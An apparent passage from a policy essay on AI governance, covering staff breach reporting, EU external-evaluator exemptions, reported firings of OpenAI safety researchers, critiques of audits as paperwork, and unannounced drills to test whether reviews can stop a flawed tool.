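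Employees can sometimes see more than any outsider. Anthropic shares the full version of each Risk Report with at least 200 staff, who can report possible breaches anonymously. The board receives quarterly updates on these breach reports, and any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. Staff know enough to spot a misleading claim, but their salaries and shares depend on the company.

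The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment. Signatories are exempt if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or if they searched early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is practical because few organisations can test for dangerous abilities, but a company that sets a tight schedule may find that no suitable evaluator is available. Evaluators who do take part have no power under the Code to block the release.

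Outside evaluators also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 9 October 2026 for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, and that the company said the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, which Korbak considered part of the job. Whichever account is right, staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, so companies need to write down the rules for these conversations in advance.

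### Are reviews mostly paperwork?

Plenty of evidence supports the view that these processes are mostly paperwork. Agencies left required fields blank, a city accepted audits it had barely checked, and a bias audit based on random numbers could satisfy an employer's lawyers. Paperwork can also do harm by reassuring people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't say how many applicants from each group it covered.

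The main reply is that the records let other people find these failures. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because employers had to publish their audits, and Brookings could count the gaps because agencies had fields to fill in. Without published records, a stop is hard to interpret. According to FedScoop, the US Small Business Administration told GAO that all 21 AI uses on its internal 2024 list had been decommissioned, paused or never deployed by March 2025. The agency hadn't published its inventory at the time, so the public couldn't tell which systems had been stopped because of a risk and which had never been finished.

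Reviews have also changed some decisions. Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot after measuring the results, and Veterans Affairs pulled back four deployed uses around the federal deadline. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed releasing an open-weight model to run more safety tests, then released it in August. Organisations do sometimes wait or stop, but these cases don't show how often a review should have stopped a system and didn't, since those failures may never become public.

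Stricter rules could make the evidence less reliable. One of Anthropic's arguments for dropping its required pause, as Williams and Freund describe it, was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could be very costly. A company can reduce this incentive without giving up the rule by letting people who gain nothing from a release decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

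An organisation can also test its own review process before a real problem arises. The benefits agency could give its official a realistic file in which the tool wrongly flags 3% of honest claims, without telling the project team that it is a drill. If the launch date doesn't move, the agency has learned that its review can't stop the tool, and it can fix the process before any claimant loses a payment.
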